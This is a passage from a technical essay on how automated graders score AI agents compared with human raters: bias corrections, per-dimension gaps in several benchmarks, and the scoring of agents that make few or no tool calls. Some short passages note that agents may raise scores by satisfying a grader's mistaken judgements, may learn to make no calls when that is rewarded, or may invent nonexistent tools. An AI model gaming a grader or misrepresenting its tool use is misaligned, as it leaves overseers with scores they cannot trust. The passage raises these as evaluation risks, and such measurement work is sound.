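| Observed pass rate | 46% | 49% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 41% | 47% |
| Corrected with error rates pooled over both agents | 33% | 39% |
| Corrected with each agent's own error rates | 41% | 30% |

The worse agent still ranks first after the correction, and its false lead grows from 3.4 points to 5.4 because dividing by J widens every gap. Pooling equal numbers of labels from both agents doesn't help, and no other shared correction could. A shared correction applies the same increasing linear function to both pass rates, so the agent that the grader passed more often stays ahead.

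*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure with real models answering biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw scores from the grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. Tuned prediction-powered inference with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points, and the interval (5.9 to 23.7) missed the true value. Even separate labels may not give a reliable comparison when a grader is this poor on one system.

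Fiedler recommends measuring J for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to share a correction between the systems, but one that includes zero doesn't show that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions the intervals included zero, yet the shared correction still put Qwen ahead with high confidence when the two models were nearly tied. The check also needs many labels. With 100 per agent, the 95% margin on the difference between specificities of 0.80 and 0.65 is about 15 points, as large as the difference, so a developer would fail to detect the difference about half the time.

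Labelling each agent separately is therefore safer, but the work grows with every agent. At 47 minutes a run, 100 labels take about 78 hours. Collecting 100 labels for each of the seven agents in *iPrefBench* would mean rating 700 of the 910 runs by hand, so the grader would save little work. Thirty labels per agent would take about 165 hours in total. With a ρ² of 0.4, the correction would make each set of 30 about as precise as 43 labels alone, with a margin of roughly 15 points on each success rate. The correction saves more effort when a developer has thousands of runs from a few agents. In Divekar's production test, which was closer to that situation, the method used 100 human labels and 8,400 model judgements to rank three versions of a search system that raw scores couldn't separate. A live test confirmed the order, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%.

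### Conditions on the labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference assumes that people label a random sample of the runs under study. If they label only the runs that finished quickly, or drop the ones they find ambiguous, they will measure the grader's errors on an easier set of runs. Arawjo recommends sampling at random within each agent's runs or, when all the agents attempt the same tasks, labelling the same subset of tasks for each agent. As in any paired study, these labels must not be used to develop the grader.

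Small samples can also make a grader look perfect. If it matches all 30 labels, the estimated correction and its estimated uncertainty are both zero, even though the grader could be wrong on nearly a tenth of runs. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two made-up labelled runs per agent, one that the grader wrongly passed and one that it wrongly failed. This leaves the estimated bias at zero but widens the interval.

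Error rates measured last month apply today only if neither the grader nor the kind of run has changed. Developers can keep the grader the same by not changing its model or prompt, but keeping the runs similar is harder. A new version of an agent may fail in ways that the grader is worse at detecting, and training an agent on the grader's scores rewards such failures. Developers would then need human raters to label some of the new runs.

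The corrected score is also only as accurate as the human labels. If raters wrongly passed a tenth of the example agent's failed runs, the correction would give about 47% instead of 41%. More labels from the same raters would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 47%.

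## Which scoring dimensions show the largest gaps

An overall score doesn't show which aspects of an agent's work a grader may judge well or badly. In recent studies, automated graders came close to human raters when judging what an agent was trying to do and whether it finished. They did much worse at judging whether a step made progress, whether a goal was achievable and whether the agent had caused side effects. However, some low agreement figures mostly reflect disagreement among the human raters, and others come from samples too small to rank the dimensions.

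### Comparing one dimension at a time

The grader and at least two raters should score each dimension separately, using the same criteria. Developers can then calculate the mean signed and mean absolute differences for each dimension, dividing by the length of the scale if the scales differ.

Each gap needs the disagreement between raters beside it. If g is the grader's score and h₁ and h₂ are the scores of two raters, the grader's excess gap is:

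excess = ½ (mean |g − h₁| + mean |g − h₂|) − mean |h₁ − h₂|

Suppose a grader differs from the typical rater by 0.6 levels on planning and 0.4 on tool use, while the two raters differ from each other by 0.6 on planning and only 0.1 on tool use. The grader's gap is larger on planning, but its excess over the gap between raters is 0 for planning and 0.3 for tool use. The developer should improve how the grader judges tool use, and rewrite the planning criteria so that people can agree on them.

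Testing many dimensions produces false alarms. If a grader is unbiased on eleven dimensions and a developer tests each at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 43% when the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of dimensions. The standard error multiplier used to calculate each confidence interval then rises from 1.96 to 2.50 for four dimensions and 2.84 for eleven.

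To check whether one dimension has the largest gap, a developer can resample the scored runs with replacement thousands of times and rank the dimensions by gap each time. Each draw should keep all of a run's scores together, because they are correlated. If the same dimension has the largest gap in only 40% of the samples, the developer can't conclude that it is the worst one.

### A ranking that could be chance

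*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) tested a grader that scores every turn of an agent's run on four dimensions: goal alignment (whether the agent was pursuing the right subgoal), result verification (whether it checked its work), efficiency, and use of information. Three experts scored 50 turns from 25 tasks using the grader's rubrics, which gave 200 pairs, each with a grader score and the experts' average score.

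Correlation with human ratings was lowest for result verification (0.886), followed by use of information (0.903), efficiency (0.911) and goal alignment (0.924). Kappa values followed the same order, rising from 0.829 to 0.872. Wu and colleagues suggest that agreement was lowest on verification because judging how much checking is enough is more subjective.

That is plausible, but the differences are too small to support it. With 50 turns, the 95% interval is about 0.87 to 0.96 for goal alignment and 0.81 to 0.93 for verification, before correcting for the four comparisons. The experts' agreement (kappa 0.874) is pooled across all four dimensions, so it doesn't show whether they also found verification hardest. The paper also reports no signed differences, so the grader could be lenient on one dimension and harsh on another.

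Many of the verification scores may also carry little information. In one of the paper's worked examples, the grader gives 0.50 for verification on five of six turns, which is the default before the final turn, according to the paper. A better test would use turns where the agent had a result to check.

### Dimensions on which people disagree

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) shows how comparison with human scores can reverse a ranking. The researchers built an agent that studies a small neural network, guesses what each component does and plans an experiment to test each guess. Two people and two language models scored the agent's descriptions of the network's overall task and of each component's role, and whether each planned experiment would test the guess. For every item, the researchers kept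 the lower of the two human scores and the lower of the two model scores.

| What they scored | Items | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between models and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the overall task | 62 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Description of a component's role | 110 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Validation plan | 110 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The gap between how well the models agreed with people and how well the two people agreed with each other was largest on the overall task. This was clearer in a smaller set of 40 task descriptions, where each model's kappa with each person was 0.73 or 0.74 and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.96. The models agreed with people least on validation plans, but the two people agreed with each other only as well there.

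Khan and colleagues left validation plans out of the benchmark's official metrics and used human ratings of the plans in their main analysis. This seems sensible, since matching raters who often disagree with each other is weak evidence of whether a plan was sound. Raters in the Universal Verifier study also agreed less about process than about outcome.

### Feasibility and progress

On other process questions, people agree with one another but not with the grader. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 computer tasks into an average of nine subgoals each, most of which depend on earlier ones. For each step of an agent's run, an annotator recorded which subgoal the step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer first labelled the same steps without seeing the annotator's labels.

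The study used macro-F1 to measure agreement. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The table shows results for the best grader, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

| Question about each step | Grader's macro-F1 | Human macro-F1 | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
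| Which subgoal did it target? | 97.0 | 98.4 | 0.987 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 | 0.847 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 | 0.869 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 | 0.940 |

Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective. For example, a menu option can seem missing until someone opens the right submenu. People agreed slightly less on these two questions. But the human score fell by 7 points between the first question and the second, while the grader's fell by 35, so subjectivity probably explains only a small part of the gap.

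The grader missed most of the steps that people marked as targeting an infeasible subgoal. People marked 15.3% of steps this way, while the grader marked 5.1%. Even if all its flags were correct, it would have found only a third of these steps, and its macro-F1 could not have been much above 72. More reasoning made the problem worse, because with reasoning switched off the same model flagged 9.7% of steps and had a macro-F1 of 67.5.

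Different instructions may explain part of the gap. The annotators had detailed definitions, under which a subgoal was infeasible if a required file was missing, even if the agent created an invalid substitute. Repeating a check didn't count as progress. In the published prompt, the grader is only asked whether each subgoal is feasible, being progressed towards and completed. Adding the annotators' definitions to the prompt would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

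The gap affects some of the benchmark's comparisons between agents. For example, the grader labeled 86.5% of Claude Opus 5's steps as making progress, compared with 85.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's. This one-point difference means little given the gap between the grader and human raters.

### Eleven dimensions of coding work

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated grader with human raters on 56 programs and other files produced by coding agents. Two people scored each one from 0 to 2 on eleven dimensions. A third person read their scores and reasons, inspected the work and set the reference scores. The grader scored everything three times, and the researchers paired its rounded average on each dimension with the reference score, which gave 616 pairs.

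In the table, "running" means the grader needed evidence from using the program, and "source" means it could judge from the code. Bias is the grader's mean signed difference from the reference.

| Dimension | Evidence | Weight in total | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between grader and people | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement implementation | Source | 22.5% | 0.30 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
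| Code execution | Running | 20.0% | 0.62 | 0.28 | +0.16 |
| Data authenticity | Running | 7.5% | 0.31 | 0.27 | +0.16 |
| Readability | Source | 7.5% | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Robustness | Source | 10.0% | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Time and memory use | Source | 5.0% | 0.41 | −0.01 | +0.14 |
| Repair cost | Source | 5.0% | 0.16 | 0.06 | +0.12 |
| Architecture | Source | 7.5% | 0.32 | 0.31 | +0.03 |
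| Interface and interaction | Running | 7.5% | 0.53 | 0.13 | +0.12 |
| Information presentation | Running | 5.0% | 0.37 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Feature richness | Source | 2.5% | 0.29 | 0.11 | −0.23 |

The grader fell furthest short of human agreement on time and memory use (by 0.42), interface (0.40) and code execution (0.34). These results give mixed evidence on whether graders struggle when scoring requires running the program. Interface and code execution require it, but time and memory use does not, and the grader came within 0.1 of human agreement on the other two dimensions that do.

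The sample of 56 items is too small to establish whether the gaps are real. Even if each kappa has a standard error of only about 0.11, which is optimistic for this sample size, the margin of error on the difference between two kappas is about 0.3. Allowing for eleven comparisons raises it to about 0.44, and none of the three shortfalls would then be clearly different from zero. The researchers also appear to have refined the grader's instructions on the same 56 items, so its agreement on new work could be lower.

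The near-zero kappas for readability and robustness probably don't reflect large errors. Every score was within one level of the reference, and the two human raters' kappas with each other were also close to zero. The kappas are probably low because nearly all the work got the same mark, which lowers kappa even when the scores are right.

The two original raters scored feature richness 0.70 below the reference on average, three times the grader's gap. The third person evidently understood the criterion differently from both of them, so the grader's bias on this dimension depends heavily on one person's interpretation.

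### Telling the causes apart

A grader may lack evidence that the raters had. In Trace2Eval, the grader had to start each program and try it out, so code with a fault it never triggered would seem to work. The lenient scores for code execution fit this explanation. Giving the grader the raters' screenshots and notes on what they tried would test it. If the grader's agreement with the raters then rose towards the human level on interface and execution but not on the other dimensions, it had been missing evidence. If agreement didn't change at all, the grader was misjudging what it saw.

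Vague score levels also make people disagree with one another. ClawTrack's rubrics describe one band of scores from 0.4 to 0.6 and the next from 0.6 to 0.8, so a score of 0.6 belongs to both. Two people who chose the same band could give scores a full level apart. This may explain some of the small disagreements between the grader and experts, since 87% of their disagreements were within one level. Repeating the study with a single score for each description would show whether the overlap matters. Clearer levels should bring people closer to one another and to the grader, but if the grader is at fault, it would still differ from people after they agreed.

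Precision is low for rare events even when a grader detects them fairly well. Lù and colleagues asked people and graders whether each web agent had succeeded, had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and had kept repeating the same actions. The table shows the results for a grader using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent succeed? | 61.5% | 86.1% |
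| Did it risk side effects? | 7.2% | 70.8% |
| Did it repeat itself without progress? | 78.6% | 46.4% |

More than nine in ten of the grader's side-effect warnings were false. The published recall figures imply that people had marked side effects in about 72 of the 1,106 test runs, or 6.5%, so random warnings would have had a precision of 6.5%. The grader flagged 71% of those runs, but it also flagged roughly 64% of the runs that people considered clean. These false alarms, more than the rarity of side effects, explain its low precision. If it had flagged only 5% of clean runs with the same recall, its precision would have been about 50%. With its actual error rates, its precision would be only about 53% even on a sample split equally between runs with and without side effects, where random warnings would get 50%.

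Showing the grader the final page didn't improve its precision on side effects, which stayed between 6.5% and 7.2% whether it saw the page's text, a screenshot, both or neither. Missing evidence could still explain the low precision, because the final page may not show what an agent changed earlier. A list of every change would be a better test. On repetition, recall was 16.8% when the grader saw both the text and the screenshot. Removing them raised recall to 59.1%, although precision fell from 92.5% to 78.1%. Perhaps the page distracted the grader from the list of actions, where repetition is easiest to see.

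Lù and colleagues report agreement between human raters only for success, so it isn't clear how consistently people recognise a risk of side effects. The phrase "could lead to" leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

A grader may also form an overall impression of a run and let it influence every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. ClawTrack's grader scores all four dimensions in one response, though its prompt includes a warning against this effect. The correlations between its scores on different dimensions ranged from 0.49 to 0.67 across 13,641 runs. Wu and colleagues take these moderate correlations as evidence that the dimensions measure different things, but a halo effect could still account for part of them. Comparing them with the correlations between the experts' scores would help show how much.

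A more direct test is to edit a run so that only one thing changes, such as deleting the step where the agent checks its total. The verification score should fall, but if the goal alignment score also falls, the grader is probably not judging the two separately. Scoring each dimension in its own call should then reduce the problem.

Trace2Eval publishes scores for 19 combinations of model and agent software, before and after the agents revised their work. In all 38 cases, the score for requirement implementation is 2.0 points higher than the score for code execution, and the score for information presentation is 1.6 points higher than the score for interface. A halo effect would make these scores rise and fall together, but it wouldn't keep the gaps constant to a tenth of a point. It looks as though someone calculated the individual scores by adding fixed amounts to broader group scores.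 If so, the individual scores can't show which dimensions an agent is weak on.

### How a composite score hides a gap

Most benchmarks combine their dimensions into one score. If the composite is a weighted average, its mean signed difference is:

D = Σ wₖ d̄ₖ

where wₖ is the weight of dimension k and d̄ₖ is the mean signed difference on it. A large gap in a dimension with a small weight hardly affects D, and gaps in opposite directions cancel. In Trace2Eval, the grader's largest bias was −0.23 on feature richness, but with a weight of 2.5% it lowers the total by only about 0.3 points out of 100. Over all eleven dimensions, the weighted bias is +0.02 on the 0–2 scale, or about 1 point out of 100. Ignoring the signs, the average bias is 0.11, or nearly 6 points.

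ClawTrack's composite gives verification little influence too. The score for one turn is:

turn score = goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × verification)

If the grader misjudges verification by 0.4, the turn score changes by at most 0.08. The same error on goal alignment changes it by 0.32 when the bracketed term is 0.8. The composite score could therefore closely match human ratings even if the grader judged poorly whether agents check their work.

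The feasibility gap in OSWorld-Pro similarly almost disappears on the benchmark's task-level measure, which compares the share of subgoals completed according to the grader with the share according to people. The grader scores 93.0 and a second person scores 96.0. This supports using the grader to compare how much agents complete, but not how quickly they recognise that a subgoal is impossible.

Other ways of combining scores, such as the all-or-nothing rule in *MM-ToolSandBox*, can make a gap larger. ClawTrack multiplies its separate outcome score by 0 if the grader finds a serious safety violation, so one false alarm gives a perfect run a zero.

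A small gap between the grader's and people's composite scores also doesn't show that the grader's scores on individual dimensions are reliable. After coding agents in Trace2Eval revised their work using the grader's feedback, their total scores rose by an average of 10 points and their user-experience scores by 17. Half of the user-experience score is the interface dimension, on which the grader's kappa with people was 0.13. Some of the gain may therefore come from agents satisfying the grader's mistaken judgements. Blind human ratings of the interfaces before and after revision would show how much they improved.

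## How graders score agents that use few tools or none

On a single dimension, a grader can score most agents close to how human raters do but differ greatly on one kind of agent. Tool use is the clearest example. In one study, a grader scored tool use within about 3 points of human raters, on a 100-point scale, when the agents had many tools and used them. For an agent that could do little more than read the data, the gap was 25 to 32 points. The grader scored that agent higher than the raters did, so by their standard it penalised the agent too little. Their standard could also be wrong, because some tasks don't need tools.

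### The BiasInspector study

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BIASINSPECTOR*, built a system that looks for bias in tables of data. A user might ask whether patients' insurance affects the medical care they get, or whether one age group dominates a survey. The system has 46 tools for tasks such as loading data, measuring bias and drawing charts. The researchers compared four designs, each running on GPT-4o and on Llama 3.3 70B:

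- The full BiasInspector has a primary agent that does the work and an advisor agent that reviews its plans and its choice of tools.
- The single-agent version has only the primary agent.
- The ReAct agent, named after a common method of alternating reasoning with actions, has the same tools.
- The self-reflection agent relies on the model's own reasoning and has tools only for basic data reading.

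The grader ran on o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. It read each agent's log and report, then scored the agent from 0 to 100 on communication with the user, planning, tool use, adapting the plan and summarising the results. The rubric divides the scale into five bands of 20 points. The paper also reports an Integration score, which it doesn't define but which appears to be an overall score.

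To validate the grader, Li and colleagues had human raters score 120 runs using the same criteria. That works out to 15 runs for each combination of design and model, which is consistent with the published averages, since each could be the mean of 15 whole-number differences in score. The table shows the mean absolute difference between the grader's scores and the raters' scores, first for GPT-4o and then for Llama.

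| Dimension | Full system | Single agent | ReAct agent | Self-reflection agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 4.20 / 3.80 | 4.07 / 3.93 | 3.86 / 4.07 | 4.13 / 3.60 |
| Planning | 5.67 / 6.07 | 6.13 / 6.40 | 5.53 / 5.80 | 6.27 / 5.40 |
| Tool use | 2.93 / 2.80 | 3.20 / 2.60 | 9.87 / 10.20 | 31.80 / 24.60 |
| Adapting the plan | 3.80 / 4.20 | 4.13 / 3.73 | 4.47 / 3.93 | 4.53 / 3.67 |
| Summary of results | 4.87 / 4.93 | 5.07 / 4.73 | 5.27 / 5.20 | 4.80 / 5.13 |
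| Integration | 3.53 / 3.73 | 3.27 / 3.87 | 4.20 / 4.40 | 5.60 / 5.40 |

Fifteen runs are few, but the same pattern appears with both models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the other four dimensions, the grader's gaps for the self-reflection agent were about the same as for the full system, so the grader wasn't worse at judging that agent in general.

### How far the results support the grader

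Li and colleagues say that the gaps outside tool use were generally within 5 points, but 14 of those 40 averages are above 5, including all eight for planning. None is above 6.4. The excess is minor, since two people who chose scores at random within the same 20-point band would differ by 6.7 points on average.

More seriously, the paper doesn't report how much the human scores varied. The GPT-4o version of BiasInspector averaged over 90 for communication, planning and summaries. A grader that gave all of that version's runs a 90 might also have differed little from the human scores on those dimensions.

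The paper reports no signed differences between the grader's scores and the raters', so the only evidence that the grader was too lenient on tool use is the researchers' description. They say the raters marked the ReAct agent down because it used few tools with little variety, and gave the self-reflection agent the lowest scores. The grader also marked both agents down, but by less. Li and colleagues conclude that the grader captured the important differences and is sensitive to tool use.

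That is a fair conclusion for a developer who only wants to know which design uses tools better, but it doesn't hold for the size of the difference. If the grader was too lenient on every run of the self-reflection agent, it understated the difference in tool use between that agent and the full system by 29 to 35 points with GPT-4o and by 22 to 27 points with Llama.

This error is easy to miss in averages. The two self-reflection averages for tool use account for about 24% of the total gap over the five dimensions, and without them the average gap falls from 6.0 points to 4.8. On Integration, the self-reflection agent's gap was only about 5.5 points. If Integration is close to a simple average of the five dimensions, an error of 31.8 points on tool use would change it by only about 6 points. A pooled correction wouldn't help, because it leaves the differences between agents unchanged.

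The validation appendix also leaves out the number of raters, how well they agreed with one another and whether they knew which system they were scoring. *PAST-Bench* reports more of this. Its two scorers didn't know which model or agent software produced each sample. They gave identical scores on 83.3% of samples and came within 0.25 of each other on 97.9%. Researchers can't fully hide the design of an agent that calls no tools, because raters can see it in the log, but they can avoid telling raters which system is their own. They can also check whether two people would give the same score to a run without tools. If people differ by 30 points on such runs, the grader's gap is no larger than the gap between people.

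### A tool-free agent that could read data

In the paper's experimental set-up, the self-reflection agent has basic data-reading tools, but the validation appendix describes it as unable to call tools at all. Under the rubric, an agent that uses no suitable tools or methods scores between 0 and 20, and one that uses a few badly chosen tools scores between 20 and 40. The agent's band could therefore depend on whether the person scoring it counts reading a file as using a tool.

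Two scores more than 20 points apart can't be in the same band, so the average gaps of 31.8 and 24.6 mean that the grader's and raters' scores fell in different bands on at least some runs. If the raters gave the GPT-4o version 0 every time, the grader's average was 31.8, well inside the second band. That would fit a grader that gave credit for a few poor tools where the raters found none. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't publish the individual scores.

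Another weakness of the published rubric is that each band describes communication, planning, tool use and analysis together. An agent that explained its findings clearly but called no tools wouldn't fit any band, and a grader that looked for the closest overall match might give it too much credit for tool use. The published rubric is a summary, so the full prompt may define the dimensions separately.

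A developer could test both explanations by adding a sentence to the rubric on how to score a run without tool calls, then having the grader rescore the 30 self-reflection runs. If the gap fell to the usual 3 to 6 points, the unclear rubric would be the likely cause.

The ReAct agent's lower scores mean something different, because it had every tool that BiasInspector had but used fewer of them, whereas the self-reflection agent had no such choice. A buyer can reasonably penalise both agents, since a system without the necessary tools is worse. But someone training the underlying model should penalise it only for decisions that were open to it.

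### Scoring an empty list of calls

Li and colleagues' full name for the tool-use dimension is "Efficiency in Tool Execution and Dynamic Adjustment". Efficiency usually means the share of calls that were useful, which is undefined (0/0) for an agent that made no calls. Without misreading the word, one grader might give such an agent a high score because it wasted nothing, and another might give it a zero because it achieved nothing with tools.

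A scoring program has to assign some value in this case. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, tested language models that grade an agent's planned tool calls. They compared the models with a fixed program that checks the plan against a list of expected calls. The program gives separate scores for choosing the right tools, using the right parameters, putting the calls in order and covering the whole request. Its parameter score is:

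parameter score = Σ s(g) / max(|G|, 1), or 1 if G is empty

G is the list of calls the agent made. For each call g in G, s(g) is 1 if the parameter names match the expected ones exactly, 0.5 if there are extra names, and 0 if a required name is missing or the tool was not on the expected list. An agent that makes no calls gets full marks for parameters, on the reasoning that it got none wrong.

The other three scores limit the damage. The table shows what the formulas give when a task needs three calls.

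| What the agent did | Tools | Parameters | Order | Coverage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made no calls | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Made only the first call, with a required parameter missing | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Made one call, to a tool that was not expected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that does nothing gets the same average score as one that makes a reasonable start, and a higher one than an agent that tries the wrong tool. If a developer used these scores as a reward, an agent unsure which tool to call would do better to call none.

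This rule has almost no effect on the published results. Every task in AgentJudgeBench needs between two and five calls, and Verma and colleagues excluded empty and unreadable plans before the models graded them. The exclusion also means the benchmark can't measure how well those models score an agent that makes no calls.

Like the program's rule, the instructions to the language models favor high scores. The grader is told to give 1.0 on each score unless it finds a clear violation. Verma and colleagues tried a default of 0.5 on hard tasks, with the expected calls hidden from the grader. Agreement with the program rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest agents, but by at most 1.0 point for the other three. Verma and colleagues conclude that the default of 1.0 gives weak agents too much credit. This may be especially true when a necessary call is missing, because the grader has to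 notice something that isn't in the plan.

### A rule that over-penalises correct non-use

A scoring rule can also be too harsh on agents that rightly call no tools. AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, propose a Tool Dexterity Index. It adds up a score for each opportunity to use a tool and divides by the number of opportunities:

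- +1 for using the best tool correctly
- −1 for using the wrong tool
- −0.5 for ignoring a better tool
- 0 for using no tool when none was needed

The researchers add 1 to the index and divide by 2 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that makes the right choice every time then scores 1 if every opportunity called for a tool, 0.75 if half of them did, and only 0.5 if none did. The rubric also has no clear rule for scoring an agent that calls a tool when none is needed, unless that counts as using the wrong tool.

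This makes a middling score hard to interpret. In the paper, an agent that relies mainly on step-by-step reasoning has the lowest index, 0.54, although it completes 81.7% of its tasks, more than the ReAct agent's 79.3%. An agent would score 0.54 if it was right every time and only 9% of its opportunities called for a tool, or if every opportunity called for a tool and it ignored 61% of them. The results don't show which case applies, because AlShikh and colleagues simulated all the data, using assumed averages for each type of agent. For the same reason, the results aren't evidence about how well real reasoning agents use tools.

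### A prompt that credits correct non-use

*From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in its prompt for a grader that checks customer-service agents. A response is correct and earns a 1 if the agent chooses the right tool, or if it recognises that no tool is relevant and makes no call. Any other response earns a 0.

The next table compares the rules, assuming that a grader follows the prompt exactly.

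| Scoring rule | Calls needed, none made | No calls needed, none made |
|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues, parameter score | 1 | 1 |
| Verma and colleagues, average of four scores | 0.25 | 1 |
| AlShikh and colleagues, index from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Laskar and colleagues, grader prompt | 0 | 1 |

Laskar and colleagues' prompt separates the two cases completely, but it relies on the grader to decide whether a tool was relevant. Two of their examples show how difficult that can be. In the first, a user asked about the capital of Jamaica and the agent correctly described Kingston without searching, but the reference answer was a call to a search tool. The graders GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the agent when they could see the reference answer and passed it when they couldn't.

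In the second example, a user wanted a hotel in Portland, and the agent asked for dates and preferences before searching. The reference answer was to search immediately. Without the reference, Gemini passed the agent and GPT-5 failed it. The human annotators preferred Gemini's verdict.

People's judgments of the missing call in the Portland case were therefore more lenient than the reference. In the BiasInspector result, by contrast, people were harsher than the grader. One example doesn't establish a general tendency, and there may be a good reason for the reference. A company might want its agent to look up every fact, even an easy one, so that its answers come from documents the company has approved. That policy would make the search necessary, and a grader would need to know about it.

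For this part of the study, Laskar and colleagues kept only the 313 requests whose reference answers require a tool call. The graders' leniency towards replies without a call could therefore only lower their agreement with the references. A fair test of the prompt would also include requests that should be answered without one.

### When calling no tool is a skill

Laskar and colleagues did test agents on such requests. For each of the 300 requests in When2Call, the agent must decide whether to call a tool or do something else, such as answer directly or ask a question. The table shows how often three voice models made the right choice.

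| Model | Call needed | No call needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 92.7% | 43.9% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 85.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 74.1% | 58.8% |

All three models were better at making necessary tool calls than at avoiding unnecessary ones. A grader that checked only for necessary calls would rank Qwen3-Omni first. If requests that need a tool and requests that don't counted equally, GPT-Realtime-1.5 would lead by 79% to 68%. Marking agents down for using few tools would favour the model that calls them too readily.

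Agents make unnecessary calls in text-based tasks too. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a model's internal signals to decide whether it needs a tool. The method reduced calls by 38% while lowering accuracy by only 1.7%, so most of the calls it removed can't have been essential. A rater who rewards the number and variety of calls might score an agent lower for using this method, even though the agent does almost as well with fewer calls.

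Unnecessary tool calls can also make the result worse. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares each model's performance without a tool to its performance when it must always use one. Tools often helped when the model did poorly without them, but could lower performance when it already did well.

Sometimes an agent needs a tool it doesn't have. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests this case and finds that many agents invent a tool or misuse an irrelevant one, even in simple scenarios. An agent that says it can't complete the task makes no calls and produces no result, but it deserves a better tool-use score than one that invents a tool.

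### Were the raters right about the self-reflection agent?

A low score for tool use is probably reasonable for the self-reflection agent on most of Li and colleagues' tasks. The largest two datasets have 32,561 and 60,843 rows, and a language model can't reliably measure how strongly two columns are related by reading that many rows. The other designs had tools that calculate it, but the self-reflection agent had to estimate the answer, perhaps from a sample of rows or from what the model had learned in training about a widely used dataset.

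The accuracy results fit this view with GPT-4o but not entirely with Llama. Agents rated the severity of bias on a five-level scale, and the paper converts their average error into a similarity score, where 100% means a perfect match with the reference.

| Model | Full system | Single agent | ReAct agent | Self-reflection agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 76.5% | 67.7% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 66.7% |

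With Llama, the self-reflection agent was slightly more accurate than the ReAct agent, which had the full toolset. On questions that didn't name the type of bias, the self-reflection agent was the most accurate of the four designs, at 71.9%.

However, these differences are weak evidence that tools were unnecessary. The benchmark has only 100 tasks, 24 of them with questions of this kind, so a lead of a few points could be chance. The scale also makes high scores easy to get. If the true levels were evenly spread, an agent that always chose the middle one would score 70%. The reference answer is the most severe result of five bias measurements, which appear to be the same ones in the agents' toolset. If so, agents that call the tools have an advantage, whether or not the most severe result best describes the data.

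The larger difficulty is that tools were useful on nearly every task. A rater who judged whether the agent needed a tool would have given the self-reflection agent a low score, but so would a rater who simply disliked seeing no tool calls, and the study provides no way to distinguish them.

### A test that crosses need with use

To separate the two, a developer needs runs in which agents correctly made no tool calls. The test would have four groups of runs, one for each combination of whether a tool was needed and whether the agent used one.

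Tasks should come in pairs that differ mainly in whether they need a tool. For a data-analysis agent, one task could ask whether an age group dominates a table of ten rows, and its partner could ask the same about a table of 30,000 rows. The When2Tool benchmark, by Sun, Liu and colleagues, is a ready source of material. Its 18 environments have controlled levels of difficulty, and tools become necessary because a calculation is too large, or because the model lacks the knowledge or can't carry out the steps reliably. Few benchmarks are built in pairs. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, lists 13 related benchmarks and describes none of them as paired.

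The developer would then confirm which tasks need a tool by running each one several times with calls forbidden and several times with calls required, as in *To Call or Not to Call*. A task needs a tool if the agent usually fails without one and usually succeeds with one. If a task's results don't match its planned group, the developer should move it to the other group or drop it before anyone scores tool use.

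These runs also supply the four groups. Every log should show the same list of available tools and omit the instruction that forbade or required calls, so that raters judge each run as if the agent had chosen whether to call tools. The raters and the grader would give separate scores for tool use and outcome.

For the raters, and again for the grader, the developer calculates the penalty for making no calls:

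penalty = average tool-use score with calls − average tool-use score without calls

The penalty for using few tools or none should be large on tasks that need a tool and zero or negative on tasks that don't, because tool calls add nothing there. Runs on tasks that don't need a tool are especially informative because the agent will usually get the right answer with or without one, so a wrong answer is unlikely to explain a low score for tool use.

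The next table shows how each explanation would affect the scores of runs without calls.

| Explanation | Tool needed, none used | Tool not needed, none used |
|---|---|---|
| The grader overlooks missing calls | Raters low, grader higher | Both high |
| The raters penalise any run without calls | Raters low, grader higher | Raters low, grader higher |
| The grader and the raters both penalise any run without calls | Both low | Both low |

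The BiasInspector results match the first column of the first two rows, and the study has almost nothing to put in the second column.

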